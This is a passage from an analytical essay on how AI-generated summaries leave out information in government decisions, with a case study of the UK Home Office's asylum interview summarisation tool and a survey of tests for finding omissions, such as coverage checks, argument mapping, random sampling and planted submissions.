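A footnote saying that "this summary may not include all views" would leave the minister in the same position as the second group. The minister would need to know the one-in-ten rule to correct the figure, and nobody knows the equivalent rule for a language model.

Professionals who use incomplete data every day make the same mistake. In a preliminary draft, *Mislearning from Selected Crime Data*, González, De Martini and colleagues (2026) tested senior officers of Colombia's national police, whose job includes predicting crime from citizens' reports. The officers saw the number of reports from two imaginary neighbourhoods and the share of crimes reported in each, and had to say which had more crime. For example, 60 reports from a place where people report 60% of crimes imply 100 crimes, while 40 reports from a place where they report 20% imply 200.

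When the neighbourhood with more reports also had more crime, officers were right 77% of the time. When they had to allow for reporting rates, as in this example, they were right only 41% of the time, worse than chance. Given the choice, 36% did not look at the reporting rates. Officers whose latest job had involved analysing crime reports were more likely to look than those in administrative roles, so relevant experience seems to help.

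Two findings suggest that better presentation may not fix the problem. Making the reporting rates more prominent did not reduce the neglect, unlike the reminder in Bonn. González and colleagues also gave some officers advice from an algorithm that had already made the correction, but officers who neglected the reporting rates often overrode it when it contradicted the raw numbers. Reminders may work better on students facing an unfamiliar puzzle than on officials with a settled way of reading their data.

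### Decisions that nobody can compare

An official who approves the ferry timetable may eventually find out how it worked, but nobody will know what the official would have decided after reading a fuller summary. If three patients miss dialysis in January, the hospital may record the missed appointments and the ferry company may receive a complaint. The department will learn that its summary was at fault only if somebody connects these events with a letter from the previous spring that the summary left out.

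False statements are easier to discover than omissions. If a published summary misquotes the ferry company, the company can point to the sentence and complain. Reid would have no sentence to point to, even if she saw the briefing. An office that judges its software by the complaints it receives will therefore hear mainly about false statements. It may conclude that omissions are rare, which would itself be selection neglect.

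Better feedback might not be enough. In one version of Enke's experiment, participants first completed six extra tasks and learned the true averages soon after making their estimates. They still neglected unseen numbers as much as other participants did. Learning that an estimate was too high does not show people why, and a department would get this kind of feedback much later, if at all. In Enke's earlier experiments, people who saw the estimates of two others with the same information rarely changed their own.

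Neglect can also affect the evidence officials collect next. In another part of the Colombian study, officers' past predictions influenced which crimes became visible later, and their errors reinforced themselves. Something similar could happen with consultations. If briefings never mention hospital patients, the department has no reason to ask about them in its next consultation on ferries, and it will receive fewer letters about them.

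Readers can find out what a summary left out by opening the original documents, but having a summary may make them less likely to do so. *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026) tested AI summaries of search results with 30 users of a social science search engine. They rarely expanded the summaries to read more, and they clicked on slightly fewer results when a summary was available. The study was small, and the difference in clicks could be due to chance.

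### Summaries of summaries

Few ministers receive a summary made directly from the record. An analyst's notes become a team's report, the report becomes a section of a submission, and the private office reduces the submission to a page. If each of four steps keeps a given point 80% of the time, the chance that it reaches the minister is

0.8^4 ≈ 0.41

The person who writes the last page can check it against the submission and will find 80% of the submission's points there. But almost half of the original points were lost before the submission was finished, and the writer cannot discover that from this check.

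Information theory has a general rule for such chains, the *data processing inequality*. If Z is a fact in the record, S₁ a summary of the record and S₂ a rewrite based only on S₁, then

I(Z; S₂) ≤ I(Z; S₁)

where I measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. A rewrite can never contain more information about the fact than the version it came from, unless somebody goes back to the record. *ConCise* (2026) uses this rule to argue that an AI system which keeps rewriting its own summary will steadily lose what it found early on. The rule itself only says that information cannot increase, so a careful rewrite could in principle lose nothing.

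In practice, some information is usually lost. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) tested a system in which AI agents interview somebody, extract the main information and then answer other people's questions about it. Each hand-over lost or distorted something. The system also presented inferences and uncertain claims as confidently as facts the person had stated, much as the head of unit in the kind of chain March and Simon described passes on an analyst's conclusion without the analyst's doubts. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found distortion when models processed the same text repeatedly, though it mainly tested chains of translations.

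A chain of summaries can also form inside a single tool. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) examined AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals and found 37 cases in which the reviewer said something was missing from a paper that contained it. It explains that the AI had more to read than it could hold at once, so it summarised what it had read and lost details. Similarly, if a minister asks a chatbot what a briefing left out, the chatbot may wrongly say that the briefing doesn't mention hospitals because its own summary omitted them.

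Adding stages can sometimes improve a summary. With some models, the two-level method that Cunningham and colleagues tested balanced early and later speakers more fairly, and its intermediate notes can be checked if the department keeps them. Extra stages become a problem when each person or program sees only the previous version.

### Omissions that look like agreement

If two analysts summarise the same responses independently, one may mention the dialysis patients and the other may not. A head of unit who reads both summaries will ask why. Suppose each analyst has a 30% chance of omitting the point:

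both omit it: 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%

only one omits it: 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%

If two analysts each have an independent 30% chance of missing a point, they disagree in 42% of cases, which exposes the gap, and both miss the point in 9%. If they use the same model and it always makes the same choice, they never disagree, and both miss the point in 30% of cases.

Few departments would pay for two summaries of everything, so the larger effect is probably across offices. Suppose ten departments each hold a consultation in which somebody warns about access to hospitals. If each briefing has a 30% chance of omitting the warning, three of the ten will lack it on average, whether people or a model wrote them. If ten teams of people make independent mistakes, the chance that all ten briefings lack it is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. If all ten teams use one model with a consistent blind spot, the chance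 could be as high as 30%. Ministers comparing their briefings would then see no sign that any department had heard about the problem. AlgorithmWatch warns that apparent consensus among officials may only mean that their chatbots gave similar answers.

Using models from several companies probably won't fully solve this, because the best evidence suggests that their omissions overlap a good deal. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) had 13 models summarise medical abstracts, sections of scientific papers and meeting transcripts, at lengths from 10 to 200 words. The researchers broke the source material into individual claims and recorded which ones each summary kept. The models generally prioritised similar information, and models from the same family were not consistently more alike than models from different families.

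The models' priorities matched people's only weakly. The researchers asked experts to rate how important it was for a summary to answer particular questions, and the correlation between these ratings and what the models kept averaged 0.24, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The experts also disagreed with each other, with correlations from 0.60 for meetings down to 0.16 for astrophysics papers. Because the experts only rated questions and did not write summaries, the study cannot show how similar human omissions are. The newest models tested date from 2024.

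Research on other tasks also finds that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models make more similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

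Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is r, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. For the three models, that is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, so asking all three is barely better than asking one. Spiro gives typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. At 0.2, three people are worth about 2.1 independent forecasters. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the human figures come from other research, and an event that nobody expected counts as an error for every forecaster at once.

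None of these three studies measured omissions, but the Colombian results are more hopeful on that problem than they look. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. In a legal test, nobody knows which model to believe, but an official comparing summaries can collect every point that any model included and check the doubtful ones against the record. Using different models is therefore more useful for finding omissions than for choosing an answer by vote, provided the models don't all omit the same points.

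Some of the narrowing may come from the later training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) compared models' solutions to climate change before and after this training, and found that specialised models can preserve a wider range of ideas. They also cite research in which 27 models produced a narrower set of claims than a basic web search. Both results concern what models write from their own knowledge, whereas a summary is based on a source text.

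### The case for a single filter

A shared blind spot is easier to find than hundreds of different ones. A department can give a model the same letter a hundred times in an afternoon to see how often it leaves out the dialysis patients, but it can't do that with 500 analysts. The results would also be a fair guide to the model's later behaviour. In the study of 13 models, repeated summaries by the same model kept largely the same claims (agreement of 0.75 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect). Once a fault and its fix have been found, one change to the software reaches every office, whereas retraining 500 people takes far longer and some of them will leave.

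In practice, human filters are also less independent than those in the ten-department example. Analysts in one ministry attend the same courses, use the same templates and know what the minister wants to hear. Their shared omissions can also look like consensus, and they are harder to study because analysts, unlike an AI model, can't be copied for experiments.

These advantages exist only if somebody runs the tests and a fix is available. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, measured the gaps between parties in their models' summaries, but the remedies they tried did little to close them. A supplier can also replace the model after the department has tested it.

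Cost is a weaker objection to checking for omissions, since Lin and colleagues' software can check a hospital summary for between 3 and 13 US cents. The software learned what matters from summaries clinicians had written, so it will probably miss whatever those clinicians tended to leave out.

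## A case followed through: AI summaries of UK asylum interviews

In April 2026 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, gave all its asylum caseworkers a tool that summarises interviews with applicants. The tool, Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS), runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, spent six months collecting ministers' answers and official documents for that report. Asylum Policy Search (APS), which finds and summarises official information about applicants' home countries, had already been available to caseworkers since July 2025. If a summary of the ferry consultation leaves out one letter, the minister may still hear about dialysis from somebody else, but an asylum claim often depends on what one person said in one interview.

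### From the interview to the appeal

A caseworker has to decide whether an applicant has a well-founded fear of persecution. An invented applicant, Nadia Karim, tells her interviewer about two protests, a night in police custody and her escape. On page 31 of the transcript, she mentions that officers came to her sister's flat looking for her a fortnight after she left. The visit matters because it suggests the police would still want her if she went back.

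Her account can lose such a detail before any software processes it. The borders inspector, ICIBI, examined asylum casework in 2025. *The UK Home Office Asylum Machine Is Moving Faster*, a critical blog post about ICIBI's *An inspection of asylum casework*, reports that interviewers were supposed to finish in two hours. More than 80% of caseworkers said this was too short, and inspectors found that some interviewers had asked applicants to limit their answers. Applicants may correct the record of their interview, so Karim can add the visit if she mentioned it and the transcript omits it.

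GPT-4o condenses a transcript that can run to 50 pages or more, and might write that Karim attended two protests and that the police held her overnight and released her without charge. All of this is true, but it leaves out the visit to her sister's flat. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) points out that applicants never see the summary and aren't told about the tool, so Karim cannot correct the summary. The Home Office has also refused to publish the prompt, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-4o is instructed to include details of this kind.

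The caseworker has both the summary and the transcript. Alex Norris, the minister responsible, told Parliament in a written answer, *Asylum* (2026), that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. A caseworker who does so will reach page 31, and the omission will do no harm. But Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, write that caseworkers do not have to check the summary against the transcript. A caseworker who relied on the summary could write that the police have shown no further interest in Karim, and refuse her claim.

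The refusal letter may then be her best chance. If it gives that reason, she or her lawyer can point to page 31 on appeal, but they have much less to respond to if it says only that her account is unconvincing.

The omission could make her look dishonest. Solicitors Journal's *GS v Secretary of State for the Home Department* describes a Congolese woman who lost her appeal partly because her witness statement included two relationships she had not mentioned in two interviews. AI played no known part in that case. But if Karim repeated the story of the visit in a witness statement, and a caseworker compared the statement with the summary instead of the transcript, the visit would look like a later addition.

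An appeal judge can read the transcript and hear Karim in person. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that immigration judges have been trained to use a restricted version of Copilot, which can summarise the evidence in a case. They are not allowed to use it for analysis, but they can ask it whether a decision has overlooked any evidence. Copilot could therefore draw a judge's attention to page 31, or could just as easily leave it out.

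| Who could catch the omission | Has the transcript | Has the summary | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karim | Yes | No | She doesn't know that there is a summary |
| Caseworker | Yes | Yes | May rely on the summary |
| Specialist who checks summaries | Yes | Yes | Checks very few of them |
| Reviewer who checks decisions | Yes | The check doesn't cover it | Sees only a sample of cases |
| Appeal judge | Yes | Apparently not | Sees the case only if Karim appeals |

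Only Karim knows about the visit without having to find it in the transcript.

### What the pilot could detect

The main evidence for the tool is the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Two decision-making units, chosen because they were available, took part in 2024. In the first eight-week phase, 60 caseworkers used ACS and 15 did not. In the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. Altogether they logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

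Caseworkers with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, by their own records. This 32% saving implies a fall from about 72 minutes to 49. Illingworth objects that these minutes were for reading the transcript, so caseworkers save time only to the extent that the summary replaces that reading. This could be more innocent than it sounds, because users described the summary as a refresher, and someone who had already read the transcript could save time by using the summary instead of rereading it. The evaluation doesn't separate first readings from later ones, so it can't show whether the summary replaced the first reading or only rereading.

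To test the quality of decisions, reviewers checked a sample from each group. They upheld a similar proportion in both, and the evaluation did not report any of the faults they found as related to the tool. The evaluation also shows that people can drop a qualifier without using a language model. Its opening summary says the tools "did not appear" to affect quality during the pilot, but its conclusion says the summary tool "did not impact on decision quality".

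The pilot was far too small to support that conclusion. If the true share of good decisions is about p, and reviewers check n₁ decisions in one group and n₂ in the other, the smallest gap that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

2.8 × √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

at the usual 5% significance level. *A quick one from me on the stats*, a blog post on Home Office statistics, gives the department's figure for decision quality in 2023/24 as 52%. If reviewers had checked every case in the pilot, the smallest detectable gap would have been

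2.8 × √(0.52 × 0.48 × (1/334 + 1/95)) ≈ 0.16

so the share of good decisions would have had to fall from 52% to about 36%. Reviewers checked only some of the cases, and the evaluation doesn't give the number. With 40 from each group, the detectable gap would be about 31 percentage points. (The 52% comes from a different measure of quality. If reviewers normally uphold 90% of decisions, the figure for all the cases falls from 16 points to about 10.)

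A realistic effect would be much smaller. Suppose one summary in five has a serious fault, and one in ten of those faults leads to a bad decision. Quality would then fall by 2 percentage points. That would mean 20 more bad decisions in every 1,000, but detecting it would take nearly 10,000 reviewed decisions in each group.

Specialists read every summary before caseworkers saw it and removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information. Caseworkers handled those claims without AI. The pilot measured only the effect of summaries that had passed a human check, and a larger pilot of the same design would have done the same. In April 2026 an MP asked what the Home Office was doing to keep faulty summaries from reaching caseworkers in the live system. Norris described human decision-making, quality checks and feedback, but did not mention specialists screening summaries before caseworkers see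 them.

The Home Office has defended its methods, stating in *Asylum*, another parliamentary answer, that it agreed them with the Cabinet Office. According to the evaluation, the pilots were small, the units were not representative and a full rollout would need further study. It reports no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but too few cases to test all groups properly.

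None of the eleven caseworkers interviewed felt that the summary had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, because people affected by automation bias may not notice it.

Only 26 caseworkers answered the survey after the first phase, and the evaluation excluded the six replies from the second. Of the 26, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly and 65% wanted to keep using it, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system* reported this last figure as less than half saying the summary gave them the correct information, which is a more serious complaint. Critics often quote the 23% who were not fully confident in the summaries, which would be six people.

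### The policy-search tool

The pilot of APS compared 50 caseworkers who used the tool with 30 who did not. Users spent 37 fewer minutes per case on country research, saving about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. The evaluation did not measure how often the tool's answers were wrong. Of the 39 users who answered a question about their confidence in the tool's accuracy, two (5%) were not confident.

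Norris said in April 2026 that specialists were still testing the policy tool. By August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had ended, according to *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, from the Electronic Immigration Network (EIN), a legal information service.

Caseworkers have to open the full policy document as well as the tool's summary. This should expose an invented source, but an overlooked paragraph in a real document would be harder to spot. In one recent case, the Home Office refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child, citing an official note that said they could safely return. *Une Marocaine demande l'asile, Londres lui oppose un rapport fantôme* (2026) reports that a judge found the note had probably never existed. It is not known whether either tool was involved.

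### What counted as a failure

After the rollout, the Home Office's specialists checked 203 interview summaries between April and July 2026. Illingworth quotes the results from the department's replies to freedom of information requests. In the first review, 139 summaries passed, 45 (22% of the 203) failed, and 19 have no stated result. Summaries that failed or were flagged went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed.

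Adding the 45 and the 30 would count many summaries twice. If the second review was final, the confirmed failures were 30 out of 203, or 15%. Open Rights Group gives both percentages and calls them significantly higher than the pilot's 9%.

The comparison is unreliable because the standard changed. In the pilot, specialists removed a summary if it was inaccurate or missing information. After the rollout, a summary failed if they judged it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or gave it 2 or less for consistency with the interview. One of the marking form's five criteria, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score does not make a summary fail.

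Karim's summary would probably pass, because it contradicts nothing in the transcript and gives a caseworker a reasonable idea of the case. A specialist could decide that a summary with a very large gap was not useful, so the form can capture some omissions. But the 22% doesn't measure how many summaries omit something important, and the true share could be higher. The rise from 9% also doesn't prove that the tool got worse.

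Open Rights Group also criticises the size of the sample, which it puts at 0.3% of all summaries. That figure assumes one summary for each of the roughly 70,000 cases the department is estimated to handle in four months. The Home Office has not disclosed the real number. If the specialists chose the 203 summaries at random, the true failure rate in the first review is probably between 17% and 28%, whether there were 5,000 summaries or 70,000, so the share makes little difference to the estimate. It matters a great deal to applicants, though, because specialists can correct only the summaries they read.

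Everyone else depends on the caseworker, who can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox. The inbox received seven reports in four months. Even if caseworkers had received only 5,000 summaries, a failure rate of 15% would mean 750 bad ones. Caseworkers may have noticed bad summaries without reporting them, since most people don't report every fault they find in software. But the Home Office's main safeguard is that a person reads the evidence, and seven reports give little reason to think that caseworkers are catching the errors.

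### Faster decisions and missed facts

In March 2026 Open Rights Group published *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion it had commissioned. The barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson wrote it, according to Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful*. They argue that failing to tell applicants about the tools is likely to be unlawful because it is procedurally unfair. They add that it may also breach data protection law, since a summary contains personal information that the applicant has no chance to correct.

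The barristers' other main arguments concern accuracy. Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits torture and inhuman treatment, so a state must rigorously examine whether somebody would face either if returned. The barristers think a process is unlikely to be rigorous enough if caseworkers may overlook important facts and there are no adequate safeguards. They also say that public law requires the Home Office to find out how accurate the tools are and how they affect decisions. If a caseworker relied on a summary and neglected the full record, the process could be irrational in law.

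This is a careful argument by lawyers for one side, and no court has ruled on it. Much of it depends on what caseworkers do in practice. The barristers could find no clear guidance telling caseworkers to consider all the original material. A month later Norris told Parliament that caseworkers must do so, which resolves that point if they have the time and follow the rule. It doesn't resolve the complaint that applicants aren't told about the summaries, because an applicant could have a right to know about a summary even if it is accurate.

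The Home Office says that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools only help them navigate interviews and policy. In a separate answer, also headed *Asylum*, Norris said that the department had assessed the effects on equality and data protection before the pilots, and intended to publish an updated equality assessment after both tools were in use. Alsherif and Deen report that the Home Office has acknowledged that it did not follow the government's AI Playbook.

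The Home Office's strongest argument is that AI summaries could shorten the wait for applicants. At the end of 2024, 90,686 cases were awaiting a first decision, and most applicants waited at least six months. EIN's *Home Office to expand AI use in asylum decision-making* quotes the department's promise to stop leaving people "stuck in limbo" by saving up to an hour per case. Over 1,000 cases, that would save up to about 27 weeks of one caseworker's time. The barristers themselves describe faster and cheaper decisions as good aims.

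Some simple arithmetic shows what the two sides would need to establish. In April 2025 an asylum appeal took nearly 50 weeks on average. Suppose that the tools shorten the wait of 1,000 applicants by one week each, and that omissions lead to some extra refusals, all of which are later overturned. Counting only time spent waiting, the tools would break even at

1,000 / 50 = 20

extra wrongful refusals, or 2% of applicants. Below that, applicants as a group would spend less time waiting. But not everybody appeals, and saving other people a week does not make up for sending somebody back to be tortured. A department that took this risk seriously would accept far fewer than 20.

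Without AI summaries, the system also makes many mistakes. According to the blog post on the inspector's report, only 54% of decisions reached the top two quality bands in the year to October 2025, against a target of 75%. More than 40% of caseworkers were leaving each year. An inexperienced caseworker reading a 50-page transcript at the end of the day can miss what is on page 31, and a good summary might point it out. The pilot could have tested this by counting the important facts that caseworkers overlooked with and without the tool, but it did not.

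There is little sign so far that decisions have become faster. Open Rights Group found, according to EIN, that the number of monthly decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, while the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. These figures don't show that the tools slowed caseworkers down, because the number of people waiting for a first decision halved in the year to June 2026, leaving fewer cases to decide, and staffing may also have changed. Most of that fall came before caseworkers had the summary tool, so it isn't evidence that summaries cleared the backlog.

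### Challenges so far

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have sued over either tool. Applicants would find it hard to do so, because nobody tells them whether a caseworker used AI on their claim. The information regulator also held in June that the Home Office could withhold information about its evaluation of the pilots, in ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026).

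Pressure has grown since Open Rights Group's report in October. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says that the regulator is investigating another refusal, this time to disclose how caseworkers use the tools and what training they had. The borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's inspections, but has not committed to examining the tools. The Home Office has promised updated evaluations.

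Parliament may change the last stage of Karim's case. *The Court That Marked Its Own Homework*, another critical blog post, reports that the Immigration and Asylum Bill would replace the tribunal that hears asylum appeals with a body whose members don't have to be lawyers.

The software will probably have to change first. OpenAI told WIRED that it will retire GPT-4 in January 2027. WIRED names that model as the basis of both tools, while Open Rights Group names its successor, GPT-4o. If the retirement covers the version the Home Office uses, the department will need a replacement. Neither the pilot nor the 203 checks will show how often the new model leaves out a detail like the visit to Karim's sister.

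## Tests that show what a summary left out

The Home Office's specialists could compare an asylum summary with a single transcript. A department whose briefing condenses 50,000 responses can't compare it with every response, so it has to choose the checks that will find the most omissions in the time available.

### Links from claims to sources

In the most familiar check, a person or a program follows the link attached to each claim in the finished briefing to see whether the source supports it. This exposes invented sources, misquotations and claims that go further than the evidence, but like any fact-check, it can't expose omissions.

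Links are also less reliable than they look. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. For each of the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the share of claims that the cited pages supported ranged from 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5). An official who only confirms that a link opens a page on the right topic therefore hasn't checked whether the page supports the claim.

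When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims that their citations supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The scoring was strict because it applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, including some that the model may not have meant the citation to cover.

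Published figures on citations vary widely, partly because they measure different things. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested three open-source research systems and found that the cited sources supported 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1% of the claims that needed a citation, counting a claim with no citation as a failure. In a larger test of the best system, Nvidia's AI-Q, 87.6% of the citations were sound but only 64.5% of the claims had adequate support, so a supplier could truthfully advertise either number.

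*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes citation accuracy of 78% to 94% on *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), but a citation quality score of only 65% for the best system in a 2026 test. The number of citations in a report doesn't show how accurate they are. On *DeepResearch Bench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reports had the most supported citations, about 111 each, but Perplexity's citations were accurate more often.

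These systems searched the open web, and a tool that works from a fixed set of responses may do better. Hirsch and colleagues found that programs summarising one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of sentences, while AI-Q's program for merging several search results made them in 62%. A sentence about one person's letter is therefore more likely to be accurate than a sentence about what "many respondents" said, and briefings mostly contain the second kind.

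A briefing's links to submissions can also help a department find omissions. A program can list every organisation whose submission the briefing doesn't cite. This works for 130 organisations, but not for 50,000 individuals, nearly all of whom would be on the list.

### Coverage by contributor

A *coverage test* checks whether the content of the source appears in the summary. An evaluator selects contributors and, before looking at the summary, lists the points each one made. The evaluator then searches the summary for each point. *Summary of a Haystack* (2024) scores each point 100 if it is fully covered, 50 if partly covered and 0 if missing. Cunningham and colleagues' method for the European Parliament automates the same idea by rebuilding each speech from the summary.

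A short briefing can't include everything, so a low score isn't necessarily a fault. Differences between groups are more informative. Suppose islanders made 200 points about the ferry timetable and the briefing includes 30 of them, while people on the mainland made 800 and it includes 320. The rates are 15% and 40%, and somebody should explain the gap. The explanation may be innocent, for example if the islanders wrote mostly about a boat that the consultation didn't cover.

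The same comparison can test a list of themes. In its benefits evaluation, the Incubator for AI checked how often reviewers found a point that no theme covered. The rate was 4.41% for respondents who reported a disability or health condition, 4.39% for those who did not and 5.80% for those who preferred not to say. This is good evidence that the list covered disabled respondents' points about as well as other people's, although the rates can't show whether the missed points were equally important.

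Coverage tests on legal documents suggest looking first for missing rare items and key arguments. *Gavel* (2026) checks case summaries against a list of what they should contain. The five best models did worst on rare items such as settlement terms, which appeared in only 8 of 100 cases. Going through the documents chunk by chunk raised recall by 28.2 points, to roughly 75%, so a model could find much of the missing information by searching for it. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) cites research that found even larger problems with coverage of key arguments than with accuracy.

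Coverage tests depend on the list of points. If the person writing the list leaves off Reid's remark about the 8.10 boat because it seems like a detail, the test won't show that the summary omitted it. A department also can't compare groups unless it knows who belongs to them.

### Whether both sides of an argument survive

A summary can mention every contributor and still misrepresent the debate. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a summary preserves the arguments for and against each proposal. A model marks which arguments in the debate support or attack each numbered proposal, or an earlier argument, and then does the same for the summary. A formula turns the results into a strength for each proposal between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means that the two sides balance.

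The researchers give every argument a starting strength of 0.2. In the simplest case, where s arguments support a proposal directly, a arguments attack it directly and nobody answers any of them, the formula is

strength = 0.5 + 0.5 × [(1 − 0.8^s) − (1 − 0.8^a)]

Suppose that a debate on cutting the 6.40 boat contains two arguments for the cut and four against. A summary keeps both arguments for it and only one against:

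debate: 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.36 − 0.59) ≈ 0.38

summary: 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.36 − 0.20) = 0.58

A proposal that faced net opposition now appears to have net support, although every sentence in the summary may be true.

Cunningham and colleagues applied the method to summaries of two European Parliament debates by two Claude models, Sonnet and Haiku:

| | Sonnet, debate 1 | Haiku, debate 1 | Sonnet, debate 2 | Haiku, debate 2 |
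|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals whose balance stayed on the same side | 26% | 19% | 53% | 47% |
| Proposals whose strength changed by 0.1 or less | 52% | 30% | 40% | 0% |
| BERTScore | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

BERTScore, the standard measure of similarity in meaning, hardly differs between the four summaries. The first row exaggerates the problem, because a proposal that moves from exactly 0.50 to 0.52 counts as a failure. The second row is a fairer guide, and its results are still poor. In the second debate, for example, a proposal to continue a programme of better regulation had a strength of 0.47. Its strength was 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's, where the model that mapped the arguments found three in favour and only one against.

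Some of the apparent distortion may come from the mapping. Claude Haiku 4.5, which did the mapping, labelled 68% of test pairs correctly, and human experts agreed with each other on only 76.6%. One of the three arguments it counted in favour of better regulation was a sentence about investing in education, research and innovation, which has little to do with the proposal. The method also doesn't yet match individual arguments, so if a summary dropped the objection about dialysis and kept an equally strong one about noise, the score would be the same.

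Even so, the method suits consultations, which usually ask about numbered proposals. To do a simple version by hand, an official can list the main arguments for and against a proposal and count how many appear in the briefing.

### Reading a random sample

For this check, somebody draws responses at random from the full record, reads them and looks for their points in the summary. If 1% of responses contain a point that the summary lost, the chance that a sample of 300 includes at least one of them is

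1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

For a share p, the sample needed for a 95% chance is roughly 3/p, as long as it is a small part of the record. In a consultation with 50,000 responses:

| Responses that make the point | Chance that a sample of 300 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 (5%) | over 99.9% | 59 |
| 500 (1%) | 95% | 299 |
| 50 (0.1%) | 26% | about 2,900 |
| 1 | 0.6% | 47,500 |

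These are the chances of finding one particular point. The Department for Transport built a calculator for the chance of finding every main theme. If there are 15 themes and the rarest appears in 5% of responses, the calculator's recommended sample is 120 responses. If each theme appears in only 1%, simple arithmetic gives about 570.

A reader also has to notice the point. If readers overlook it one time in five, the 95% falls to 91%. Finding a point once doesn't show how common it is. One response in 300 is compatible with about 4 to 900 responses in the full 50,000, so the next step is to search the whole record for other responses that make the same point.

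Campaigns can make a random sample almost useless. Four campaigns produced 48,345 of the water commission's 50,114 responses, so a random sample of 300 would contain about 289 campaign responses and 11 others. A better method is to read each campaign's standard text once and draw the 300 from the remaining 1,769 responses. People sometimes add a paragraph to a campaign's text, so software should remove the standard wording and keep the rest.

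An affordable random sample can't be relied on to find a point that only one person made, such as the harbour engineer's warning about the pier. Finding such points takes a separate search for unusual responses. The Department for Transport's tool can flag responses that contain concrete proposals, personal experiences, disability perspectives or technical expertise. The search can also include responses that software has labelled as empty. In the Scottish trial described by Makinson and colleagues, Consult used the label "No reason given" 1,086 times, while the human reviewers used it 723 times.

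The timing of the sample also matters. The benefits department had to start generating themes before its consultation closed, so reviewers checked another 200 answers to each question afterwards. Their agreement with Consult was slightly higher than before, at 0.849. The Incubator for AI didn't report how many of these answers raised a point missing from the list of themes, which would have been more useful.

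### Planting submissions with known content

Nobody knows for certain what a summary of real responses should contain. A department can instead test its software by adding invented submissions to a copy of the record, running the software on that copy and counting how many of the planted points appear in the summary. It has to use a copy so that invented respondents don't enter the real totals.

*Summary of a Haystack* does this with whole sets of invented documents, so the researchers know which documents contain each point. If a summary covers one point fully, covers another partly and misses a third, its coverage score is

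(100 + 50 + 0) / 3 = 50

A second score measures whether the summary cites the right documents. The test multiplies the two scores for each point, so a point that appears with the wrong source earns little or nothing.

For the ferry consultation, an official could plant the engineer's warning in ten versions, such as at the start of a letter, in the middle of a long complaint, with spelling mistakes, or in a campaign email. If the summary includes the warning from the short, tidy versions but not from the rambling ones, the department knows it may also be missing points from real letters that ramble. The department should decide beforehand which planted points belong in the briefing, since a good summary will leave some out.

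People rather than AI should write the planted submissions, because software is better at picking out themes in machine-written text. The Department for Transport cites research in which 20 models found between 46% and 80% of the themes in real responses and did much better on artificial ones.

A small test also gives only a rough estimate. If the AI keeps 18 of 20 planted points, its true retention rate could be anywhere from 68% to 99%. More importantly, officials can plant only the problems they have thought of.

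### Repeating the run

A model can summarize the same responses differently each time. Running it repeatedly, with small changes to the prompt, shows which points appear only by chance. The Department for Transport found that minor changes in wording affected its results, and that it had to rewrite and retest its prompts whenever it changed models.

How the department combines the runs matters a great deal. Suppose the dialysis problem has a 30% chance of appearing in any one summary, and the runs are independent. In five runs:

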